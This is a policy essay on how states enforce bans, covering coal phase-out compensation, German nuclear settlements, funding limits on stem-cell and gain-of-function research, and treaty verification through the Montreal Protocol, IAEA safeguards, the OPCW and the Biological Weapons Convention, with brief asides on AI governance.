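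Both reasons apply to coal power. Nobody can hide a coal plant, so a government needs few inspectors to close one. Closing it is difficult because companies, miners and regions lose money.

### Which countries promise to give up coal

Members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which Britain and Canada launched in 2017, pledge to close any coal power plants that do not capture their carbon emissions. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) found that the 30 countries and 22 states or regions then in the alliance had only 4.4 percent of the world's coal power capacity. Twenty-four of the 52 members had no coal plants.

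Most of the others had promised to close plants that were already old. In the United Kingdom, the average plant would be 53 years old by the 2025 deadline, while plants that had closed there since 2000 had lasted 44 years on average. The Netherlands was an exception because it had pledged to close three plants that had opened in 2015. Jewell and colleagues estimated that all the pledges together would prevent 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Existing coal plants worldwide were on course to emit about 150 times as much.

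The researchers then compared 69 countries that got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal, 14 of which were members. The members were richer, had better-rated governments, used and mined less coal, and had older plants. In half of the member countries, the average age of coal plants was above 33 years, compared with 12 in China and 14 in India. Electricity demand had grown by 116 percent in China over the previous decade and by 1.5 percent in the average member country.

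To find out which of these differences mattered, Jewell and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates the probability (p) that a country is a member. They tested 11 characteristics, and the simplest model that fitted the data well needed only two:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + b × quality of government + c × coal's share of electricity

The estimate of b was positive and the estimate of c was negative, so a country was more likely to belong if it had a better-rated government and less likely if it relied more on coal. Members had less air pollution than other coal users, so cleaner air probably wasn't their main motive for joining. Jewell and colleagues conclude that countries join when they can afford the cost, and that the benefits of membership may matter less.

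### Why capacity and low dependence are hard to separate

A regression separates the effects of two factors by comparing countries that are similar in one but differ in the other. The coal data include few such countries, because rich, well-governed countries also tend to depend less on coal. The more closely two factors move together, the less precisely a regression can estimate the effect of either. If their correlation is 0.9, for example, the margin of error for each effect in an ordinary regression is about 2.3 times as wide as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Having only 14 members in the sample makes the estimates even less precise.

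State capacity and dependence on coal may also influence each other. A capable government may have replaced coal with gas or nuclear power decades ago, which would make its low dependence today partly a result of its capacity. A powerful coal industry may also corrupt officials and so lower the government's rating. Wealth could also explain both capacity and dependence. A regression on data from a single period cannot easily distinguish between these possibilities.

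The unusual countries are therefore the most informative. Germany got 46 percent of its electricity from coal, more than any alliance member, and mined about half of that coal itself. It still planned a phase-out, which suggests that a capable government can overcome high dependence, although the plan was very expensive. Countries with similar means can evidently choose differently. Japan had almost the same coal share and government rating as the Netherlands, and its plants were older, but it abandoned its plans for a phase-out after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011.

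The government rating is also an imperfect measure of capacity. It comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy, and it reflects corruption, transparency and whether outside interests have undue influence over elected leaders. A high rating may show that a government is independent enough to defy coal companies, but not that it has the staff and money to close their plants. The study examined promises rather than closures, so it is better evidence of governments' willingness than of their capacity.

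### What governments pay to close coal plants

Many governments that promise to give up coal also promise to compensate those who will lose by it. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, by Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, identified 43 countries with a dated pledge to end coal power and 24 with compensation policies. It estimated total compensation of $209 billion, with a range from $163 billion to $258 billion, for the 21 countries where an estimate was possible. The table shows the six largest programmes and two smaller ones.

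| Country | Planned end of coal power | Compensation ($ billion) | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2030 | 66 | Domestic and EU |
| Indonesia | 2040s | 55 | Foreign donors |
| Vietnam | 2040s | 43 | Foreign donors |
| Poland | 2049 | 15 | Domestic and EU |
| South Korea | 2050 | 12 | Domestic |
| South Africa | No date | 9 | Foreign donors |
| Spain | 2030 | 2.1 | Domestic and EU |
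| Canada | 2030 | 1.2 | Domestic |

The figures for Indonesia and Vietnam are much less certain than the rest. Donors had initially committed only $16 billion to the two countries, and Nacke and colleagues assumed that support would continue until the last plants closed. Counting only initial commitments would have given a worldwide total of about $127 billion.

Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge had a compensation policy. Countries with small fleets and little or no mining planned to pay less than $2 billion or nothing. The United Kingdom, where most plants were already near the end of their lives, was not among the 24 countries with compensation policies.

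This pattern fits the claim in the paper's title that compensation is necessary, but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows whether Germany or Poland could have adopted the same pledge without paying. The payments may also partly reflect how well coal companies and regions lobby.

Workers receive little of the money directly. About 65 percent was for regional development, 23 percent for coal companies, and 6 percent for unemployment benefits and retraining. These figures exclude the donor partnerships with Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, which had not yet divided up their funds.

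Payments to China and India on the same terms would be enormous. Nacke and colleagues found that existing programmes pay an average of $37.50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that an early closure prevents. They multiplied this by the emissions that the two countries would avoid if they closed their plants quickly enough to limit global warming to 1.5°C:

- China would avoid 60 billion tonnes, at a cost of about $2.2 trillion.
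- India would avoid 26 billion tonnes, at a cost of about $1 trillion.

The combined cost of $3.2 trillion, with a range of $1.7 trillion to $6.9 trillion, is 15 times all existing coal compensation. A slower phase-out, consistent with 2°C of warming, would cost about $2.4 trillion. Either phase-out would cost roughly as much each year as all the world's official development aid, which was $176 billion in 2021.

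These figures are a rough guide at best. The existing programmes cover only 5.8 billion tonnes, so the calculation applies their average price to an amount about 15 times as large. Wages and land prices are also far lower in India than in Germany, which could make closures cheaper. But the two countries have younger plants and many more people who depend on coal, which could raise the cost.

Domestic funding for coal compensation has never exceeded 0.1 percent of national income a year in any country, even wealthy ones. Nacke and colleagues interpret this as a possible limit on what governments will pay from their national budgets. They also warn that compensation may encourage some companies and governments to build more coal plants if they expect to be paid later for closing them.

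### How German courts turned a ban into a bill

After the Fukushima accident, Germany passed a law in 2011 requiring all its nuclear plants to close by the end of 2022. A year earlier, the same government had extended the plants' operating lives. The power companies argued that the reversal amounted to expropriation and claimed losses of about €19 billion, according to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*.

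The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out in 2016. It ruled that the law did not expropriate the companies, though it did restrict their property rights. The court required the state to compensate them for electricity that an earlier law had entitled them to generate but that they no longer could, and for investments they had made in the months when they could rely on the longer lifetimes.

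Parliament responded in 2018 with a law that offered up to €1 billion. In 2020 the court found that law inadequate too, and DW's *Vattenfall wins case against German nuclear phaseout* (2020) reported that the government would have to rework the whole scheme. The government settled with the companies in 2021. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* gives the amounts as €1,425 million for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON.

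The total of about €2.4 billion was 13 percent of what the companies had claimed, but the government had to fight for ten years over how much it owed for a ban it had already enacted. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, had also taken Germany to international arbitration. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the companies agreed to drop that case and all their others as part of the settlement. The dispute did not keep the reactors open, and the last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

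Germany tried to avoid a similar fight over coal by agreeing on payments in advance. Its 2020 coal law allocated €4.35 billion to the two main producers of lignite, a soft brown coal, and they gave up the right to sue. Operators of hard-coal plants had to bid in auctions, and those that asked for the least money closed first. The maximum payment fell over time, and operators that waited too long risked having to close without payment. In the first auction, plants with about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity closed for €317 million.

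Under any compensation scheme, a company knows better than the government how much its plant is worth, and in a negotiation it has every reason to exaggerate. An auction helps with this problem. Nacke and colleagues note that critics have accused the German government of overpaying coal companies relative to the value of their plants. Most of Germany's money, however, went to coal regions, for which a government commission had recommended €40 billion before the law passed.

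Other legal systems give owners less protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that Kansas could ban brewing without compensating a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value. Afghan farmers received almost nothing for the poppy they could no longer grow. Strong property rights make a ban more expensive for the state, but they also make companies more likely to believe the state will keep its side of a deal.

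### Stem-cell research after 2001

A government that funds an activity can stop funding it without compensating an owner. Research on human embryonic stem cells shows how much withdrawing funds can achieve when other funders are interested. These cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, which made them promising for new treatments. But scientists obtained them by destroying embryos a few days old, which many Americans considered wrong.

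On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory. Only about 20 of those lines proved usable. The decision did not outlaw any research, and it allowed the field its first federal funding. Scientists could still create new lines with other funds, but they had to do so without federally funded equipment, so some laboratories bought a second set of microscopes and incubators.

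*Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, measured the effect by using citations to track how much US and foreign scientists built on earlier discoveries. It compared stem-cell research with work that the policy did not affect, and estimated that US output in the field fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and the gap then narrowed.

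The recovery came mainly from scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators. Elite universities can attract private donors more easily, and collaborators abroad could use cell lines that US federal money could not support. Some researchers left the United States, including Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist in California who moved to the University of Cambridge in 2001.

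In November 2004, Californians responded to the federal funding restriction by voting to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research, to be spent over about ten years. That was roughly $300 million a year, while the federal government was spending around $40 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. Lawsuits delayed most of the grants until 2007, so this money could not have caused the field's initial recovery.

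President Obama lifted the limits in 2009. In January 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, introduced a milder restriction when it stopped approving new embryonic stem-cell lines. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, notes that lines NIH had already approved remain eligible for funding. There are now hundreds of them, so the effect on research will probably be smaller than in 2001.

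### The first pause on dangerous pathogen research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial ones make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Supporters argue that the work helps scientists recognise threats in nature. Critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape and cause a pandemic.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. It asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected around 20 projects, and NIH later exempted about half of them. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, as The Verge Today (2017) reported, after officials had designed a new review process.

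The pause probably stopped a larger share of the work it covered than the stem-cell limits did. Companies hoped to sell stem-cell treatments, but there is no market for a more contagious virus. Research on such viruses also needs secure laboratories, which are expensive to run and often depend on public money. There seems to be no study of the pause comparable to the one by Furman and colleagues, and 20 projects would be too few for their method. It is therefore unclear how much research continued abroad or with private money.

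A later case shows that universities can replace government research funds with their own money. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus. When NIH asked why the researchers had not consulted the agency first, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

### The 2025 order and what has followed

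On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would no longer accept applications for such work. In June it said it would terminate existing funding and gave scientists until the end of the month to report whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. *Science* reported in July that NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including work on tuberculosis.

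Officials cut off the money in days but took much longer to decide what to ban. A lasting rule required them to separate the dangerous experiments from the rest of biology. The White House was supposed to publish a detailed policy by early September 2025. When it missed the deadline, a former NIH adviser told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

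The policy's ban covers any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it to resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating one that has died out. Experiments that only have the potential to produce such outcomes fall into a separate category, which the government may fund after a review.

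The review has several steps:

- The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposed work could fall into either category.
- If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist to assess the risks and plan how to avoid them.
- A single national board then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency that would pay for it.
- The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said that the rules did not apply.

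This system needs few inspectors because scientists assess their own work. Penalties are important because some scientists will misjudge their work or have an interest in doing so. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The threat can also affect work that the government does not fund. Institutions with federal life-science money have to report dangerous research that others pay for, although the policy does not forbid that research. A university that receives $300 million a year in federal life-science grants could lose $1.5 billion over five years if it hid a $2 million private project. Hiding the project would be worth the risk only if the chance of losing the grants were below about 1 in 750. A private company with no federal grants does not face that loss. The policy only encourages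 such organisations to adopt similar safeguards, though failing to do so may count against them if they apply for federal money.

According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, Trump's order also called for a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research that receives no federal funding. The 2026 policy states in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation. It exempts most purely computational work, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents.

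By late 2026 the ban on funding was in force, but much of the system for carrying it out was not yet in place. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said that projects it had flagged would remain paused until it set its own requirements. Agencies had until mid-November to publish their guidance, but Harvard Medical School's list, which includes notices up to 16 November, still described NIH's requirements as pending. The number of suspensions may overstate how much research the ban will end, because some of the paused projects may be permissible. It is too early to know how much of the work will find other funders.

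### When other funders step in

The effect of withdrawing public money depends on how much of a field the government pays for and how much of the loss others make up. If output is proportional to funding, then:

fall in activity = government's share of funding × (1 − share of lost funding that others replace)

If a government provides 80 percent of a field's funding and withdraws it all, activity falls by 80 percent if nobody replaces the money. If others replace nine-tenths of the loss, activity falls by only 8 percent. If the government provided just 10 percent of the funding, activity cannot fall by more than 10 percent, however strictly officials enforce the rule.

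Withdrawing funds can also delay work that it cannot stop, because replacing the money takes time. US stem-cell research lagged for about two years before it began to catch up. The work stops for good only if no other funder steps in, which is most likely when it is expensive, promises no profit and has few supporters in other governments. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so withdrawing public research grants would leave most of that work untouched.

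## How have groups of states enforced bans on one another?

A government can send police to a factory within its borders, but no police force stands above governments. When states agree to ban something together, each has to enforce the ban at home, and the others have to find out whether it does and respond if it doesn't. The deterrence condition for firms therefore needs an extra term when the violator is a state:

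expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that other states act × cost of their action to the violator

If other states detect 90 percent of violations but act on only 20 percent of those they detect, they penalize 18 percent of all violations. Detecting every violation would raise this only to 20 percent.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these checks for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does so for chemical weapons. The table compares these two regimes with the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Most of the budget figures come from UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*, IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and OPCW (2025). The staff numbers and the Biological Weapons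 Convention's budget are approximate.

| Agreement | Inspectorate | Budget | Staff | Help for weaker members | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | None; members report their own data and scientists sample the air | $965 million for 2024–2026, for its aid fund | 50 | Fund pays the extra cost of complying | Loss of aid or trading rights |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA | €442 million in 2026, including €171 million for verification | 2,500, including 300 inspectors | €129 million in 2026 for peaceful nuclear projects | Referral to the UN Security Council |
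| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW | €83 million in 2026, including €33 million for verification | 500 | Training and protection against chemical attack | Loss of voting rights, referral to the UN |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | $2 million a year | 4 | Small projects that donors choose to fund | Complaint to the Security Council |

International inspection is cheap compared with enforcement inside a country. Between 2007 and 2016, Brazil's environmental agency and space research institute together had about $685 million a year, far more than the IAEA now has for checking nuclear material worldwide. The IAEA needs less because governments license, record and police their own nuclear industries, and its inspectors check the results. This works only as long as governments declare what they have.

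### Why every country joined the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They rise into the upper atmosphere and help destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol and its later amendments, rich countries had to end almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

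The Montreal Protocol's trade rules were meant to keep any country outside the agreement from becoming a haven that made cheap CFCs for everyone else. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could avoid these restrictions only by showing that it met the same limits as members.

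The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions became more powerful as more countries joined. A non-member lost a fifth of its potential customers when members made up a fifth of the world market, but most of its export sales and foreign suppliers of CFCs once they made up four-fifths. Fear of losing markets seems to have been one reason South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992.

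Trade rules alone would have been harsh on poor countries, which had done little to cause the problem and would have had to pay for new equipment. China and India refused to join without financial help. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

According to the Multilateral Fund, its budget was $160 million for 1991–1993 and between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023. The 2024–2026 budget is almost twice as large because it includes about $429 million from the previous period, according to UNEP. New contributions are $175.2 million a year. IISD reported that governments were due to negotiate the amount for 2027–2029 in November 2026.

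The budgets of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund since 1991 add up to about $6.2 billion, even when money carried over from one budget to the next is counted twice. Compensating China and India for giving up coal, at the average price of existing programmes, would cost about 500 times as much. Rich countries could afford to pay for the end of CFCs partly because CFCs were a small part of the economy.

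The environmental group IGSD (2023) attributes the Protocol's success in large part to the Fund. That is plausible, but CFCs were also easy to stop because a few chemical companies produced most of the supply and could make money from substitutes. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, so parties have had little need to use the trade restrictions since. The Protocol is therefore good evidence that payments and trade rules can bring states into a ban, but weaker evidence that they would work on a product without a good substitute.

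### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used for making bubbles in insulating foam. Members reported ending production by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster each year. By 2013 the decline had slowed instead.

Scientists can estimate emissions without visiting a factory, because CFC-11 comes only from human activity and they know roughly how fast it breaks down:

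emissions = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed

The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about 2 percent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total shrinks by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 50,000 tonnes during that year.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, probably because someone was making the gas again. They had measured it at remote stations, so they could locate the source no more precisely than eastern Asia. Investigators from a campaign group then interviewed Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

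A 2019 study traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei in eastern China. It used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that pick up polluted air from the mainland. When a plume with extra CFC-11 arrived, the researchers used wind data to calculate where the air had been over the previous days. Repeating this for many plumes showed which areas the gas came from.

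China announced new inspections and enforcement after an international outcry, according to Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021). The table shows the measured change reported in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021).

| Period | Worldwide emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
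| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

CFC-11 emissions fell quickly, but the exposure of illegal production may not have caused the whole decline. Factories that make CFC-11 also tend to release two related chemicals, and emissions of these from eastern China had already begun to fall. NOAA concludes that production there declined during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have come before the scandal. At the time, the Chinese government had been closing polluting factories for other reasons.

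It is also unclear whether the breach has completely ended. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the worldwide decline in emissions, give or take 30 points, and there are too few monitoring stations to locate the rest. Emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than without illegal production. Part of that excess may be CFC-11 leaking from foam made illegally in earlier years, which later inspections cannot prevent.

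Related chemicals have since raised further doubts. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region released about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. These emissions do not prove a violation, because the Protocol allows factories to make other chemicals from carbon tetrachloride. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* describes a similar problem with CFCs, which the Protocol also permits as ingredients for other products. Air measurements can detect an escaped gas but cannot always show whether the factory that released it broke the rules.

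The Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, but private firms later cheated anyway. Members imposed no trade sanctions over CFC-11. China's central government had accepted the ban and could enforce it once outsiders had shown where to look. This kind of detection depends on a gas that mixes through the atmosphere and lasts for decades. Proposals for verifying limits on AI rely on chips and data centres instead.

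### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return it may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and get help doing so.

Safeguards work much like an audit. A state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of its facilities. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, measure samples, and install seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. At the end of a period, the stock should satisfy:

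closing stock = opening stock + material received or produced − material shipped or used

A gap larger than measurement error could mean that the state has diverted nuclear material to a weapon. If the state cannot explain the gap, the IAEA's 35-country board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The current verification budget works out to less than €60,000 per activity, including the work of analysts and laboratories, although voluntary contributions add to this. The amount of material under safeguards is growing, but members refused to raise the regular budget in line with inflation, which left the plan for 2026–2027 €51 million below the original proposal. Members also pay late. The EU complained that they still owed €124.2 million,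 nearly a third of what the agency had charged them for 2025.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Throughout the 1980s they found nothing seriously wrong with the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter.

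The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found that Iraq had employed thousands of people and used an old enrichment method that needed a lot of electricity and that Western governments had not expected. Inspectors had counted the declared material correctly before the war. They missed the programme mainly because their task did not normally include looking for material or sites that a state had not declared, rather than because they lacked staff or money.

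The IAEA changed its methods in response. Its board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and the agency began using satellite images and intelligence from member governments. Inspectors also started wiping surfaces with cloth and testing the dust, because enrichment leaves particles that are very hard to clean away.

In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that requires states to report also on uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. About 140 states have brought the agreement into force. The states that most need watching can decline to sign it, but other governments can draw conclusions from their refusal.

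### North Korea's withdrawal

Using the improved methods, the IAEA quickly caught North Korea making a false declaration. North Korea allowed its first full inspections in 1992 and declared a small amount of plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. IAEA laboratories found that the samples did not match the declaration, because North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency demanded to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

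Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council has imposed sanctions since then, but North Korea has still built dozens of weapons.

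Detection had worked, but other states could not agree on a penalty that North Korea feared more than giving up its nuclear programme. An attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. Economic sanctions depended on China, North Korea's main trading partner, which did not want the North Korean government to collapse. The treaty also lets members leave with three months' notice, so a state can acquire knowledge and equipment while a member and then withdraw. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's aims.

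### The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites

Iran has stayed in the treaty, but its cooperation has varied. The IAEA concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. A 2015 agreement with six other powers limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 percent and gave inspectors more access in return for relief from sanctions. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran exceeded the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. If enriched further, to the roughly 90 percent typically used in bombs, that stock would be enough for around ten weapons by the IAEA's usual measure.

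On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But IAEA (2025) reported that the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites.

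A second war began in late February 2026, and IAEA (2026) says the agency stopped all field verification in Iran that month. By June the United States and Iran had signed a preliminary deal to end the fighting. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported the IAEA's warning that any promise not to build a weapon would need thorough checks. In September, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

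The position at the end of November 2026 was roughly as follows:

- Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, as Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported.
- Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA could not rule out that some had gone to a weapons programme.
- The agency had never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).
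- Iran's nuclear chief argued that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported.

Supporters of the attacks can point out that inspectors had recorded the growth of Iran's enriched uranium stock but had not stopped it, and that bombing destroyed plants that would take years to rebuild. Critics can reply that, since the strikes, inspectors no longer know how much uranium Iran has. A small hidden plant could turn the missing stock into weapons material much faster than a new programme could make it from natural uranium. It is too early to say whether the damage outweighs the lost information.

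Force can also make a later ban harder to verify by encouraging states to hide their work. Iran's nuclear chief says the country built underground sites because of the threat of attack, although a state planning a weapon would also have wanted to hide them. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by expanding its secret programme, which inspectors then failed to find.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

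The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons for all its members, including the great powers. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watched. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed to more than 70,000 tonnes. The Convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

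Most routine inspections now concern the civilian chemical industry, because many ingredients of nerve agents also have lawful uses. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. In *India's Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027 (2025)*, the Indian delegation urged it to keep to 241, the normal number before the COVID-19 pandemic. About 5,000 plants worldwide are open to inspection, so even 241 visits would reach fewer than 5 percent in a year. The OPCW inspects riskier plants more often, but an average plant can expect an inspection about once every two decades. When members approved this budget, 32 of them were behind on their payments.

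A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No state has done so in the almost thirty years that members have had this power. Governments may fear that a search which finds nothing would embarrass them, or that the other state would retaliate with a demand of its own. The power might deter some cheating, but probably not much, because it has never been used.

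Syria's record shows both the value and the limits of inspectors. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW helped remove and destroy. But it kept some weapons, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine against its own people. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed stronger measures in the Security Council.

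### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no equivalent of the OPCW. Its Implementation Support Unit has about four staff, who organise meetings, collect members' voluntary reports and put states that need help in touch with donors. They have no authority to inspect anything. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

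The UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate the possible use of such a weapon. The team would come from a list of outside experts and laboratories that the UN trains for this purpose (UNODA, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism*, 2026). Such an investigation helps after an attack but does not reveal a hidden programme beforehand.

Biological weapons are harder to verify than chemical or nuclear ones. The same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a government can destroy a small culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it later. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system because it thought inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

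Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that the group's August 2026 session ended with only a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision. The group had until December to finish.

CBW Events (2026) points out that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in this. The ban may have strengthened widespread revulsion at such weapons. But armies also have practical reasons to avoid them, since diseases act slowly and can infect the side that released them. Nobody can say how many states would have built them without a treaty.

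The Soviet Union, then one of the most capable states in the world, was the worst known violator of the Biological Weapons Convention. It had helped to write the Convention and was one of three governments that kept its official text. Soon after signing it in 1972, Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, which produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

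In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Russia's president admitted its existence in 1992. Researchers who then visited Sverdlovsk, more than a decade after the deaths, found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. The later search for the source of CFC-11 emissions used a similar method.

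The Soviet state had the capacity to cheat on this scale. It had the money to build dozens of laboratories, officials who could run them while disguising their purpose, and secret police who kept the staff quiet. A weak government would have struggled to do any of these things.

### States that cannot comply and states that will not

Scholars disagree about why states usually break international agreements. In the early 1990s, Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that most states intend to comply, and that breaches usually result from unclear rules, limited capacity or the time that change takes. They recommended help and discussion over punishment. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They argued that when a treaty requires a real sacrifice,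 states gain more by cheating, so members need stronger penalties.

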